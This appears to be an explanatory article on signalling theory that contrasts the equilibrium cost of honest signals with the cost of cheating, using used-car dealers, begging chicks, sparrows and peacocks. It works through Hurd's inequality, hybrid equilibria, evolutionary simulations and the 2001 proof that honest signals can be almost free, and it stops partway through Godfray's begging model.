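# Equilibrium cost and the cost of cheating in honest signalling

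## Two different costs of a signal

Signalling theory is the part of game theory that deals with communication between parties who know different things and may want different things. Biologists use it to study courtship displays, threats and the begging of young animals, and economists use it to study matters such as hiring. Its central problem is why a party that could gain by sending a false signal so often sends a true one. The cost that a false signal would bring is what deters cheating, and it can differ enormously from the cost of an honest signal. For decades the leading answer in biology did not separate these two costs. It held that honest signals are costly and that this cost guarantees their honesty.

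### Why honesty needs explaining

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give the example of a used-car dealer with a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. Only the dealer knows the figure. A claim of 30 would fetch a better price, and saying "thirty" takes no more effort than saying "twenty". If buyers believed whatever dealers told them, every dealer would say thirty. Buyers would then find that the claim had no connection with the car and stop listening, and a dealer whose car really did 30 would have no way to convince them. Economists call this problem cheap talk, as Penn and Számadó (2019) point out in *The Handicap Principle*. It arises only because the two sides want different things. A dealer selling to his own mother has little reason to lie, so his honesty needs no special explanation.

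A nestling begging for food is in much the same position as the dealer. The chick's body registers how hungry it is, but the parent, which has the food, cannot see this directly. As close relatives, they share some interests but not all. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe the conflict with a child that is either needy or healthy. The parent does best to feed the child only if it is needy, but a healthy child also does better with the food than without it. So a well-fed chick would gain by begging like a starving one, and if all well-fed chicks did so, parents would do best to ignore the begging.

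Many signals in nature are false. Some harmless butterflies, for example, have the wing patterns of toxic species. The puzzle is why other signals stay informative even though some signallers could profit from faking them.

### The signalling game and its equilibria

The dealer and the chick are *signallers*, who know something and send a signal. The buyer and the parent are *receivers*, who see the signal and act on it. *Quality* is the hidden fact about the signaller that the receiver wants to know, such as strength, trustworthiness, the mileage of a car or the hunger of a chick. The word implies no praise. A signal is *honest* if the receiver can correctly infer the signaller's quality from it. None of this requires intentions. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) defines honesty by a consistent correlation between the signal and some attribute of the signaller,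 and by that definition an animal can cheat without knowing it.

The signaller's strategy specifies which signal to send at each level of quality, and the receiver's specifies how to respond to each signal. A *signalling equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. These strategies can arise without anyone working them out. Among animals, natural selection can produce them, because individuals with better strategies leave more offspring.

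Two of the three kinds of equilibrium are separating and pooling. In a *separating equilibrium*, signallers of different quality always send different signals. For example, hungry chicks beg, well-fed chicks stay quiet, and the parent feeds the chicks that beg. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all signallers send the same signal. For example, no chick begs, and the parent acts on what it knows about chicks in general. Kane and Zollman's begging game has a pooling equilibrium whatever its parameter values, so a population can remain silent even where honest begging would be stable once established.

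In a *hybrid equilibrium*, signallers of different quality only sometimes send different signals. Hungry chicks always beg, well-fed chicks beg some of the time, and parents feed a begging chick some of the time. The mixture is stable because every simpler policy undermines itself:

- If parents fed every beggar, well-fed chicks would all beg.
- If all chicks begged, begging would carry no information, and parents would do better to keep the food.
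- If parents never fed beggars, even a small cost of begging would be reason enough to stay quiet.

At the balance point, a well-fed chick does equally well whether it begs or keeps quiet, and the parent does equally well whether it feeds a begging chick or refuses. The parent learns something from the begging, but less than in a separating equilibrium, and some cheating always remains.

### Equilibrium cost, cost of cheating and efficacy cost

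The *cost function* gives the cost of every possible signal for a signaller of every quality, including signals that nobody sends at equilibrium. For example, a false claim about a car has a cost even in a market where no dealer makes one. The *marginal cost* is the extra cost of a slightly stronger signal, which is the slope of the cost function.

The *equilibrium cost* is what an honest signaller loses by sending its signal when everyone plays the equilibrium. The *cost of cheating* is how much more a signaller would lose by overstating its quality than by signalling honestly, before counting the gain from being believed. A cheat weighs this loss against that gain, so including the gain in the loss would count it twice.

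Some invented figures show how much the two costs can differ. Suppose buyers pay $1,500 more for a car they believe does 30 miles to the gallon than for one they believe does 20. Claiming 20 costs a dealer nothing. The table gives the cost of claiming 30 in three markets.

| How dealers make a claim of 30 | Cost if the car does 30 | Cost if the car does 20 | Can buyers trust the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
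| They say so, and deceived buyers sue | $0 | $2,000 | Yes: a cheat would end up $500 worse off |
| They put the car through a road test, for which a worse car needs more preparation | $800 | $2,000 | Yes: a cheat would end up $500 worse off |
| They buy an advertisement at one price for all | $800 | $800 | No: a cheat would end up $700 better off |

Talk backed by lawsuits and the road test are equally trustworthy, since a dealer with a poor car would lose $2,000 to gain $1,500 in either market. Yet the honest dealer pays nothing for the talk and $800 for the road test. The advertisement also costs the honest dealer $800, but buyers can infer nothing from it. Whether a claim is believable depends on what it would cost the dealer with the poor car. The honest dealer's cost doesn't matter, so long as it stays below the $1,500 that makes the claim worth sending.

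A signal also has an *efficacy cost*, unrelated to honesty, which is what it takes to reach the receiver and be noticed. Male sparrows have a black throat patch, and birds with a more dominant-looking patch are more likely to win contests. Lachmann and colleagues treat these patches as the classic, if somewhat contentious, example of a *conventional signal*, one that costs little to produce and whose honesty depends on how receivers respond to it. Growing the patch costs the bird only the efficacy cost, which is very small. Other sparrows attack a bird whose patch exaggerates its fighting ability. Such an attack is a *penalty*, a cost of cheating that others impose once they detect a false signal.

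True and false signals alike incur the efficacy cost. A call that has to carry through dense forest takes energy whether or not it exaggerates the caller's strength. A signal may therefore be costly only because it is hard to transmit. The *strategic cost* is whatever an honest signaller incurs beyond the efficacy cost to keep the signal reliable, so the equilibrium cost is the sum of the two. Penn and Számadó doubt that the equilibrium cost can be divided this way, arguing that if the size of the investment is itself the message, there is no separate minimum to subtract. Their objection is much stronger for a peacock's train, where size is the message, than for speech, where one claim takes about as much effort to utter as another. When theorists call an honest signal free or nearly free, they generally leave out the efficacy cost.

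### Why observers look at the wrong cost

Imagine an auditor in the market where deceived buyers sue. The books show no lawsuits and no spending on claims, and the auditor might well conclude that nothing keeps these dealers honest. The $2,000 appears in no account because it works: dealers refrain from the claim that would trigger it. In the market with the road test, the same auditor finds $800 per honest claim and may credit the honesty to that sum, although an equal sum spent on advertisements secures no honesty at all. The equilibrium cost is there to measure. A cost of cheating that deters is one that signallers seldom pay, apart from the occasional cheat and the occasional victim of a mistake. (If sparrows often misread each other's patches, honest birds get into costly fights as well.)

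Biologists have made both of the auditor's mistakes. According to Penn and Számadó, the vast majority of studies meant to test whether cost keeps signals honest measured the energy or other bodily resources that animals use to signal. When such measurements suggested that nestlings use little energy to beg, some researchers began to doubt that signalling theory applied to begging. Bergstrom and Lachmann replied in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* with a model in which relatives signal honestly at no cost, which showed that begging with little energy is compatible with the theory.

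The same point applies to the peacock's train, the textbook example of a costly signal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) cites studies which found that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. Earlier researchers often responded to such findings by supposing that some other cost remained to be discovered. But the search for one was irrelevant to the question of honesty, because a large equilibrium cost would not have shown that the cost made the train honest, and a small one does not show that the train is unreliable.

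Even the equilibrium cost is hard to measure. Energy spent on a signal is an investment that may or may not lower an animal's fitness, meaning its survival and reproduction taken together. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, warned that at equilibrium the males with the largest ornaments are also those of the highest quality and have the highest net fitness. Someone who simply compared males might therefore conclude that the ornaments are harmless. To measure the cost of cheating, a researcher has to induce it. Lachmann and colleagues accordingly suggest experiments that alter the size of a signal and track what happens to the animal that carries it.

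The term "costly signalling" has added to the confusion, because it can mean that honest signallers bear a cost or that cheats would. Two standard overviews withheld the label from signals that punishment keeps honest, partly because they held that in costly signalling the honest signal itself must be costly. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, thought this too narrow. The label matters little once the two costs are named separately: punishment of cheats is a cost of cheating, and the signal's equilibrium cost may be close to zero.

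### The belief that the 2001 result overturned

The *handicap principle*, proposed by the biologist Amotz Zahavi in 1975, holds that signals are reliable because they are costly to honest signallers. Zahavi wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seemed to harm the survival of the males that carry them. He argued that this harm makes the ornament a reliable signal, since only a high-quality male can bear the burden and survive. He later extended the idea to all signals, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly" (quoted by Penn and Számadó). Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which better males advertise more, advertising is costly for every male, and females judge quality correctly. Grafen concluded that any character which signals quality must be a handicap and declared Zahavi's major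 claims "vindicated", and most readers took the model as proof.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed in 2001 that the conclusion does not hold in general. Honest signals can cost almost nothing, even between unrelated individuals whose interests conflict, provided that exaggeration costs more than it gains. Theorists already knew that this could happen when signallers fall into a few distinct classes, but had thought it impossible when quality varies continuously, as in Grafen's model. The 2001 paper gave examples of fully honest signalling at almost no cost, both in a game of Grafen's type and in the biologist Charles Godfray's standard model of begging chicks. It kept Grafen's arithmetic but changed the cost function, which Grafen had restricted to one particular form.

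This result shows that honest signals can be free, but Lachmann and colleagues did not predict that all signals in nature would be. Honest signals can have a low cost only if the cost rises steeply as soon as a signal overstates the truth, and this isn't so for every kind of signal. They expected peacocks' signals to remain costly, because a peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates and cannot punish him if he later proves to be a bad choice.

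A high equilibrium cost does not ensure honesty. Szamado (2011), in *The cost of honesty and the fallacy of the handicap principle*, argued that the cost honest signallers incur at equilibrium does not maintain honesty. Higham (2014), in *How does honest costly signaling work?*, complained that biologists had more readily accepted that such costs are unnecessary than that they are insufficient. Számadó and colleagues went furthest in their 2023 analysis, in which the equations allow the equilibrium cost to take any value, including a negative one. If the cost is negative, an honest signaller would benefit from sending the signal even if no receiver responded.

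## The condition for honesty with two types of signaller

The car market had two types of dealer, one claim worth faking, and buyers who either believed it or did not. The simplest game in which a signal can be honest or false has the same structure. It is small enough to solve completely, and the solution gives the exact conditions under which signallers are honest, partly honest or silent.

### The inequality

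Chance determines whether the signaller is a *high type* or a *low type*. The signaller knows its type, but the receiver does not. The signaller sends a signal or stays silent, and the receiver sees which it did, then accepts or rejects it. The receiver does best by accepting high types and rejecting low types, but both types want to be accepted. In courtship, a strong or weak male displays or doesn't, and the female mates with him or leaves. In an encounter between predator and prey, an animal that may or may not have noticed a stalking predator signals or stays silent, and the predator gives up or carries on. Theorists call this a discrete action–response game. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* later reported a laboratory experiment in which human participants played a version of it.

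V is the signaller's gain from acceptance rather than rejection, which for now is the same for both types. CH is the extra cost to a high type of signalling rather than staying silent, and CL is the extra cost to a low type. When everyone is honest, only high types signal, so CH is the equilibrium cost. A low type that signals is cheating, so CL is the cost of cheating.

Suppose that high types signal, low types stay silent, and receivers accept exactly those who signal. Checking each party in turn shows when this is a signalling equilibrium:

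- A high type gets V − CH by signalling and 0 by staying silent, so it goes on signalling if CH is less than V.
- A low type gets 0 by staying silent and V − CL by signalling, so it stays silent if CL is greater than V.
- The receiver already accepts every high type and rejects every low type, so it cannot do better.

The two conditions on the signaller fit in one line:

CL > V > CH

For signalling to be honest, the signal's extra cost must be more than the gain from acceptance, V, for the low type and less than V for the high type, whatever the share of high types in the population. This sets no lower limit on the high type's cost, CH, and no upper limit on the low type's cost, CL. As long as V lies between them, the two costs can vary independently, so raising the cost of cheating does not require a higher cost for honest signallers.

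Suppose that acceptance is worth 10. The table shows what each type would gain or lose by signalling if receivers accepted everyone who signalled.

| High type pays | Low type pays | High type's net gain | Low type's net gain | Who signals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 1 | −2 | High types only |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | High types only |
| −1 | 12 | 11 | −2 | High types only |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | Both |
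| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | Both |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Neither |

The first three signals are equally trustworthy, because faking any of them would cost a low type 12 for a gain of 10. If the signal costs both types 3, both send it and receivers learn nothing. If it costs both types 12, the high type's cost is the highest in the table, and neither type sends the signal.

A difference in cost is necessary for honesty in this version of the game, but not sufficient. In the row with costs of 2 and 8, the signal costs a low type four times as much as a high type, yet a low type still makes a net gain of 2 by faking it. This result conflicts with a common summary of the handicap principle, that signals are honest because they cost worse signallers more.

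### Hurd's stabilising cost and negative handicaps

The biologist Peter Hurd derived this inequality in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games* (1995). He called CL the *stabilising cost*, because it keeps low types from invading, and CH the *handicap*, because honest signallers actually bear it. Distinguishing the two costs let Hurd test the handicap principle piece by piece. Grafen's 1990 model had produced three results: signallers of different quality send different signals, signals are costly, and they are costlier for worse signallers. In Hurd's game, the first result is true by the definition of communication, and the third follows from the inequality, since CL must exceed V and V must exceed CH. The second result requires CH to be positive, which the inequality does not imply. Hurd concluded that, at an honest equilibrium, "the cost of honesty" may be one that only mutants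 who depart from the equilibrium would bear.

CH can even be negative. Hurd's example is a bird that catches insects in flight. Suppose that long tail feathers improve its aerodynamics and that a high-quality male can grow them at practically no cost. He then benefits from a long tail even if no female sees it, so CH is negative. A low-quality male does better to put the same resources into something else, such as his immune system. Females who prefer long tails will therefore choose high-quality males.

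Biologists usually reserve the word "signal" for traits that evolved to communicate, and call other informative traits *cues*. Hurd conceded that traits with negative handicaps may be cues. But the case against the handicap principle does not need them, because a trait with a handicap of exactly zero can evolve to communicate. Hurd suggested the warning colours of unpalatable animals as an example. One such signal is enough to refute the claim that all signals must be costly.

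Hurd did not expect most signals to be free, and thought that most games in which handicaps play a role would still predict costly ones. Hurd also doubted that free honest signals would occur where quality and signals vary continuously, and Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom answered that doubt in 2001. In 1999, Szabolcs Számadó had examined whether the handicap principle holds in discrete action–response games and, like Hurd, concluded that honesty does not require an actual cost. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, credit both of them and the 2001 paper with showing this.

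### When acceptance is worth more to one type

Hurd's game assumes that both types gain equally from acceptance, which is often false. A meal is worth more to a starving chick than to a full one. Bullock, in *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, therefore let the gain differ, with VH for the high type and VL for the low type. Each type now compares its cost with its own gain, so honesty requires that CH be less than VH and that CL be greater than VL.

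This small change allows signals to be honest even if they cost everyone the same. If food is worth 15 to a hungry chick and 5 to a well-fed one, and begging costs either of them 8, only the hungry chick will beg. Charles Godfray's model of begging works this way. The flat-price advertisement in the car market failed because both dealers stood to gain the same $1,500. Buyers could have trusted the advertisement if the dealer with the good car had stood to gain more than its price and the dealer with the poor car had stood to gain less.

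A signal can be honest even if it costs the high type more than the low type. In one case Bullock studied, acceptance is worth 50 to the high type and 30 to the low type. If the signal costs them 45 and 35, the high type gains 5 by signalling and the low type loses 5, so only the high type signals. In the opposite case, where acceptance is worth 50 to the low type and 30 to the high type, the signal is honest only if it costs the low type more than 50. Bullock concluded that Zahavi's two conditions, that signals be costly and that they be costlier for worse signallers, are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

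It is not obvious which type gains more in nature, and Bullock gives an argument for each. A weak animal may gain more from a given worm because the worm is large relative to its reserves, or a strong one may gain more because its metabolism makes better use of the food. The cost of cheating therefore has to be compared with what the cheat would gain. A cost of 35 deters a cheat who would gain 30 but not one who would gain 50.

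### When cheating is too cheap

If both types again gain 10 from being believed, but a false signal costs a low type only 4, full honesty is impossible, because a low type would net 6 from a signal that receivers always believed. Signalling can still persist in a hybrid equilibrium, in which only some low types cheat. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger analysed this equilibrium in 2013. Two balance conditions determine its exact proportions.

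Suppose that one signaller in four is a high type and that wrongly accepting a low type is as bad for the receiver as wrongly rejecting a high type.

1. *The receiver's balance.* Receivers will accept some signals and reject others only if they do equally well either way. With equal stakes, that happens when a signal is as likely to come from a low type as from a high type. High types are a quarter of the population and all of them signal, so signalling low types must also make up a quarter. Since low types are three quarters of the population, a third of them must signal.
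2. *The low type's balance.* Low types will sometimes signal and sometimes stay silent only if both bring them the same. Silence brings 0. A signal costs 4 and brings 10 if the receiver accepts it, so receivers must accept 40% of signals.
3. *The high type's condition.* A high type gets 40% of 10, which is 4, minus its own cost. It will always signal only if that cost is below 4.

In general, if a share m of signallers are high types, low types signal with probability m/(1 − m) and receivers accept a signal with probability CL/V. This requires CH to be less than CL.

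In a population of 100, all 25 high types signal and so do 25 of the 75 low types. Receivers accept 20 of the 50 signals, on average 10 true and 10 false ones. The signal still carries information, because it raises the chance that the signaller is a high type from a quarter to a half, but receivers don't benefit from it. They judge 75 of the 100 correctly (the 50 who stay silent and half of the 50 who signal), the same number as if they rejected everyone. Low types gain nothing over silence. Only the high types gain, and much less than they would under full honesty. If signalling costs them 2, they net 2 on average instead of 8.

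Under these formulas, doubling the cost of a false signal from 4 to 8 does not reduce cheating. A third of low types still send false signals, because their share depends only on how common high types are and on what the receiver has at stake. However, receivers now accept 80% of signals instead of 40%. Once the cost passes 10, full honesty becomes possible and cheating can stop. Counting false signals at equilibrium would therefore show no effect as the penalty rose from 4 to nearly 10, although high types would benefit throughout the increase.

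The receiver's stakes, by contrast, affect the amount of cheating. If wrongly accepting a low type does three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a high type, receivers will accept a signal only if at least three quarters of signals are true. At the balance, only one low type in nine then cheats.

The hybrid equilibrium requires receivers to prefer rejecting a signaller about whom they know nothing, a condition that Kane and Zollman state for the begging game. Otherwise they would go on accepting signals even if every low type sent them. The high type must also have some advantage over the low type. If both gain 10 from acceptance and signalling costs both 3, receivers would have to accept 30% of signals to keep low types indifferent between signalling and not signalling, and at that rate high types would gain nothing from signalling either. The advantage may be a larger gain, as when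 begging costs hungry and well-fed chicks the same but food is worth more to the hungry ones.

Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, finds the same kind of equilibrium in Michael Spence's classic economic model of education as a signal to employers. Highly productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and less productive ones 1. Education doesn't affect productivity, but a given amount of it costs a less productive worker twice as much as a highly productive one. If the cost to the less productive worker is between 1 and 2, education can separate the two types completely. If it is below 1, a hybrid equilibrium exists in which some less productive workers also get educated, and employers only sometimes treat educated workers as highly productive. Wagner argues that real job markets look more like this hybrid, since the most productive people aren't the only ones who invest in education.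 That observation is also consistent with a separating equilibrium in which people sometimes make mistakes.

### Which equilibria populations reach

The inequality is a condition for honesty to persist once established, but it does not explain how honesty becomes established. Silence can also be stable. Suppose nobody signals and receivers reject everyone. A high type that starts to signal incurs the cost CH and gains V only if a receiver accepts it, so it benefits from signalling only if the chance of acceptance exceeds CH/V. If V is 10, a high type with a cost of 9 needs more than 90% of receivers to accept signallers, while one with a cost of 1 needs more than 10%. If the cost is zero, any chance of acceptance is enough. If the cost is negative, the high type will signal even when every receiver rejects it, so the silent equilibrium does not exist.

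Theorists often simulate the evolution of signalling with the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of natural selection in which a strategy spreads when it does better than the population's average and declines when it does worse. They start from many random mixtures of strategies and count how many lead to each equilibrium. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, report such results for the Sir Philip Sidney game, the begging game that Kane and Zollman also studied. They looked at cases in which parent and chick have conflicting interests and only the honest equilibrium meets the standard test of evolutionary stability. Pooling was nevertheless the more likely outcome, and in some cases fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved to honest signalling.

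Kane and Zollman checked whether this depended on the choice of numbers. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signalling was an equilibrium and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of these games, only a tiny share of starting populations evolved honest signalling. They repeated this for games in which the signal's cost was too low for full honesty, and populations reached the hybrid equilibrium considerably more often. Finally, they gave chicks a choice between a high-cost signal that could support full honesty and a low-cost signal that could support only partial honesty. In the vast majority of these games, partial honesty was more likely to evolve than full honesty. Partial honesty was hard to reach only when the low-cost signal cost almost nothing, because the hybrid equilibrium then lies very close to one in which parents never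 give food.

Wagner got similar results in Spence's game with two quite different models of change. In one, people imitate others who are more successful, which has the same mathematics as the replicator dynamics. In the other, people choose the best reply to what everyone is currently doing. When pooling, separating and hybrid equilibria were all available, more starting populations reached the hybrid equilibrium than the separating one under both models, and most reached either partial honesty or no communication.

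These results count only to a limited extent against honest signals that are free, because honest signals in these games have a cost. In Kane and Zollman's model, a signal costs a chick the same whether or not it is hungry, and in Wagner's model, it costs the high type half of what it costs the low type. A signal costly enough to deter cheats is therefore costly for honest signallers too, which makes it hard to establish. Huttegger and Zollman object to the handicap principle on these grounds. They argue that if the cost that makes a behaviour stable also makes it unlikely to evolve, the cost is probably not the right explanation of its stability. This objection is much weaker when the cost falls only on cheats, because a high CL then does not discourage the first honest signallers. Kane and Zollman's simulations also reached full honesty more often when the signal cost less.

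*Enhancing game theory with coevolutionary simulation models of honest signalling* provides a better test by varying the two costs separately in Hurd's game. Acceptance was worth 100 to a signaller, and the costs of each behaviour for each type ranged from −100 to 100. For every combination, Harris and Bullock ran 20 simulations in which 100 signallers and 100 receivers with random initial strategies evolved over 1,000 generations. Honest signalling evolved where Hurd's inequality predicts it, including where its cost to high types was zero or negative. This is the most direct evidence that cost-free honesty can evolve as well as persist. But Harris and Bullock counted a strategy as favoured if more than 37 of the 100 signallers used it in the last generation, when chance alone would give about 25, so a population could count as honest even if many of its signallers were not.

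Bullock's earlier simulations, in which neighbours on a grid competed for 500 generations, show that the starting point can matter even with mutation. Populations that began honest stayed honest in every run that met the conditions for an honest equilibrium. When populations began at random, they often failed to become honest if high types gained more from acceptance than low types.

In Bullock's simulation model, a fluctuating mixture of honest signallers and bluffers persisted when both types gained equally from acceptance, the signal cost each type less than that gain, and it cost high types less than low types. These conditions match those for the hybrid equilibrium, which Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger analysed 16 years later. Harris and Bullock followed one such population through a cycle. By chance, more receivers came to believe signals, which made both honest signalling and bluffing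 worthwhile. Bluffers then multiplied until the signal was worth little, receivers stopped believing it, and signallers stopped signalling until the cycle began again. Between 50% and 75% of populations in this range of costs showed some honest signalling, though Harris and Bullock describe it as short-lived.

That fragility comes partly from the set-up. In Harris and Bullock's simulation, high and low types were equally common and the receiver's stakes were equal. Under those conditions, the formula for the hybrid equilibrium implies that every low type bluffs, so the populations were at the edge of the range in which partial honesty is possible. Partial honesty may last longer where high types are rarer.

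*Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2024) tested this at much greater length. According to the accompanying dataset (2024), the simulations started some populations with honest signalling and others with no signalling, ran for 1,000,000 generations, and compared average behaviour over the last 200,000 with the predicted values. Populations moved towards hybrid equilibria where these existed, but then fluctuated around the predicted values, often drastically. The 33% of cheats and 40% of accepted signals in the worked example are therefore best read as long-run averages. A biologist who sampled such a population once might find the signalling almost honest or the signal nearly worthless.

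These swings may make hybrid equilibria easier to recognise, and Chisausky and colleagues suggest looking for them in natural populations. Partial honesty can otherwise look like full honesty with some noise, as Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger noted in 2013. According to Kane and Zollman, the 2013 paper suggested checking whether receivers vary in their responses as well as whether signallers vary in their signals, since the hybrid equilibrium requires both.

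All of this evidence comes from models with only a few types and signals. Kane and Zollman point out that little is known about whether anything like a hybrid equilibrium exists when quality varies continuously. They also left mutation and random drift out of their simulations, though other work by Huttegger and Zollman suggests that mutation makes the hybrid equilibrium more important.

Honesty can also be hard to reach when nobody has a reason to lie. Huttegger and Zollman examine a game in which sender and receiver want the same thing and need only settle on what each signal means. With two equally likely states of the world, almost every starting population learns to communicate perfectly. With three, about 5% of them end up with signals that fail to distinguish some of the states. When there are two states and one is nine times as likely as the other, perfect communication is far from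 guaranteed.

Bergstrom, one of the three researchers who proved in 2001 that honest signals can be almost cost-free, told Quanta Magazine (2013) that finding a stable strategy "isn't enough to tell you whether evolution can actually end up there". That applies to the 2001 result as much as to the models it corrected. A proof that an almost cost-free honest equilibrium exists is enough to refute the claim that honesty must be costly, but it doesn't show that such signals are common, or that making cheating costly will turn a silent or partly honest population into an honest one. For that change to happen, receivers must also come to believe the signal, and how easily they do so depends on where the population starts.

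## How Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom made honest signals almost free

In Hurd's game the only possible lie is for a low type to pass itself off as a high type. But quality usually comes in degrees. Chicks are more or less hungry, and a car may do 27.3 miles to the gallon. A signaller can then exaggerate by any amount, and something has to deter even the slightest exaggeration. Until 2001 most theorists believed that this made fully honest signalling costly.

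### Why continuous quality seemed to require costly signals

Suppose cars on the market get between 10 and 40 miles per gallon, and buyers pay $150 more for each extra mile per gallon they believe a car gets. A dealer whose car gets 20 could claim 20.1 and gain $15. To keep this dealer honest, a claim of 20.1 must cost at least $15 more than a claim of 20. The same goes for each of the 300 steps of 0.1 between 10 and 40. At $15 a step, the dealer with the best car would pay $4,500 to make an honest claim, which is the entire amount buyers would add to the price.

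This reasoning wrongly assumes that every dealer pays the same for a given claim. The step from 20 to 20.1 has to cost $15 for the dealer whose car does 20, because that is the dealer it tempts, but it can cost less for the dealer whose car does 40. That dealer's costs therefore need not add up to $4,500.

Theorists were slow to see this partly because their models had such restrictions built in. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, observed that models of costly signalling had concentrated on separating equilibria. These give the receiver exact information, but the benefit of that information can be smaller than the cost of the signals. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?*, had found that costly signalling may leave both signaller and receiver worse off even when it is stable.

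One way to lower the cost of signals is to make them vague. In a *semipooling* equilibrium, signallers of somewhat different quality may send the same signal, so a parent might learn only whether or not a chick is very hungry. Theorists knew by 1998 that some of these equilibria cost almost nothing. But such signals carry limited information, so it seemed that a signal could not be both exact and low in cost. In *The Death of Costly Signalling?*, a working paper that preceded the 2001 article, Lachmann, Bergstrom and Számadó (2000) reported that exact signals could have a low cost too.

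### The toy model and the proof

The 2001 paper begins with a toy model. A signaller may claim any quality, but claiming more than its true quality is fatal. The cost D(q, s) of signal s to a signaller of quality q is 0 if s ≤ q and infinite if s > q. Signallers benefit from seeming better than they are, so each makes the highest claim it can survive, which is its true quality. Receivers can therefore infer every signaller's quality exactly, even though no signaller incurs any cost.

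Real cost functions are unlikely to jump from zero to a fatal level, and Lachmann and colleagues don't suggest that they do. They prove in five steps that the jump is unnecessary, using only smooth functions, which have no jumps or kinks.

1. *The payoffs.* A signaller of quality q gains H(q, r) from a response r, before paying for its signal. The receiver's best response to a signaller of quality q is r*(q). Since each signal at a separating equilibrium reveals one quality, signals can go by the quality they claim, and D(q, q′) is what a signaller of quality q pays to claim q′. One claim, q₀, stands for silence and costs everyone nothing. No claim costs less than that.
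2. *The signaller's choice.* A signaller of quality q that claims q′ ends up with H(q, r*(q′)) − D(q, q′). If honesty is an equilibrium, this difference is largest when q′ = q.
3. *Equal slopes.* At the top of a smooth curve the slope is zero. So at q′ = q, the marginal cost of a slightly higher claim must equal its marginal benefit: ∂D/∂q′ = ∂H/∂q′.
4. *The cost as an integral.* Silence costs nothing, so the cost of an honest claim is the sum of all the marginal costs on the way up to it: D(q, q) = ∫ (∂D/∂q′) dq′, taken from q₀ to q.
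5. *The remaining freedom.* Step 3 fixes the marginal cost at one point only, the truth. The integral in step 4 runs over the weaker claims, and there the marginal cost may be as close to zero as one likes. It only has to rise to the required value at the last moment.

The marginal cost of a signal must stay above its marginal benefit at every level beyond the honest one, or large lies would benefit the signaller even though small ones did not. Below the honest level, it must stay under the marginal benefit so that nobody gains by understating. A cost function that is nearly flat up to the honest level and steep beyond it meets both requirements.

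In the car market, the marginal benefit is $150 per mile per gallon. Suppose a dealer's marginal cost is zero for low claims, starts to rise just below the car's true mileage, reaches $150 at the true mileage, keeps rising at the same rate to $300, and then stays there. The cost of an honest claim is the area of a triangle whose height is $150 and whose base runs from the claim where the marginal cost starts to rise to the true mileage.

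| Where the marginal cost starts to rise | Cost of an honest claim | Extra cost of overstating by 1 mile per gallon | Gain from overstating by 1 mile per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile per gallon below the truth | $75 | $225 | $150 |
| 0.1 below | $7.50 | $292.50 | $150 |
| 0.01 below | $0.75 | $299.25 | $150 |

As the rise gets more abrupt, honest claims become cheaper and this lie becomes more expensive. The costs in the second column are the same for a car that does 20 and a car that does 40. Unlike in the calculation that ended in $4,500, the marginal cost now depends on the car as well as on the claim.

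With a smooth cost function, the honest dealer's cost can approach zero but never reach it. No claim costs less than nothing, so if the truth were free, it would be at the lowest point of the cost curve, where a smooth curve is flat. The marginal cost there would be zero, but step 3 requires it to be $150. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues note in *Honest signalling made simple* that a kink in the curve removes this problem. If claims up to the truth are free and each mile per gallon of exaggeration costs $200, honest dealers pay nothing.

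Siller, a doctoral student of Grafen's, had already worked out much of this in a 1997 thesis, *Strategically Developed Phenotypes and the Evolution of Signals*. It analysed a general continuous model in which signallers differ in the signal that is best for their survival. Siller concluded that completely free signals require a kink in the survival function at that point. Such a kink did not seem reasonable in general, although it could arise naturally when signallers are related. Low-cost signals required only a function that curves sharply enough. The 2001 paper does not cite the thesis. So not everyone thought low-cost separation was impossible, but the belief was common enough for the 2001 paper to list Zahavi, Grafen and Godfray among those who held it.

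### Godfray's begging chicks

The general proof reveals little about how far the cost of honest signalling can fall in a particular model, so Lachmann and colleagues worked through two. In Godfray's model, a chick signals its condition, q, to a parent. Its condition ranges from 0.5 for the hungriest chick to 2.5 for the best fed, so a chick exaggerates its need by begging as if its q were lower than it is.

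A chick that receives an amount of food r gains 1 − e^(−rq) in fitness, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The parent loses 0.08 in fitness for each unit it gives, because it can raise fewer young later. Because the two are related, each also places weight on the other's fitness. The parent weighs the chick's gain and its own loss equally. If later young will be the chick's full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, the chick gives the parent's loss half weight, or 0.04 per unit.

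The parent does best to go on feeding until one more unit would bring the chick just 0.08. The chick's gain from a further unit is q·e^(−rq), and setting this equal to 0.08 gives the parent's best response:

r*(q) = (1/q) log(q/0.08)

The logarithm is the natural one. The parent wants to stop feeding when the chick's gain per unit has fallen to 0.08, but the chick wants feeding to continue until it has fallen to 0.04. When the parent wants to stop, one more unit is still worth a net 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 to the chick, however hungry it is. To keep every chick honest, the marginal cost of begging for slightly more food must therefore be 0.04 per unit at each chick's honest signal.

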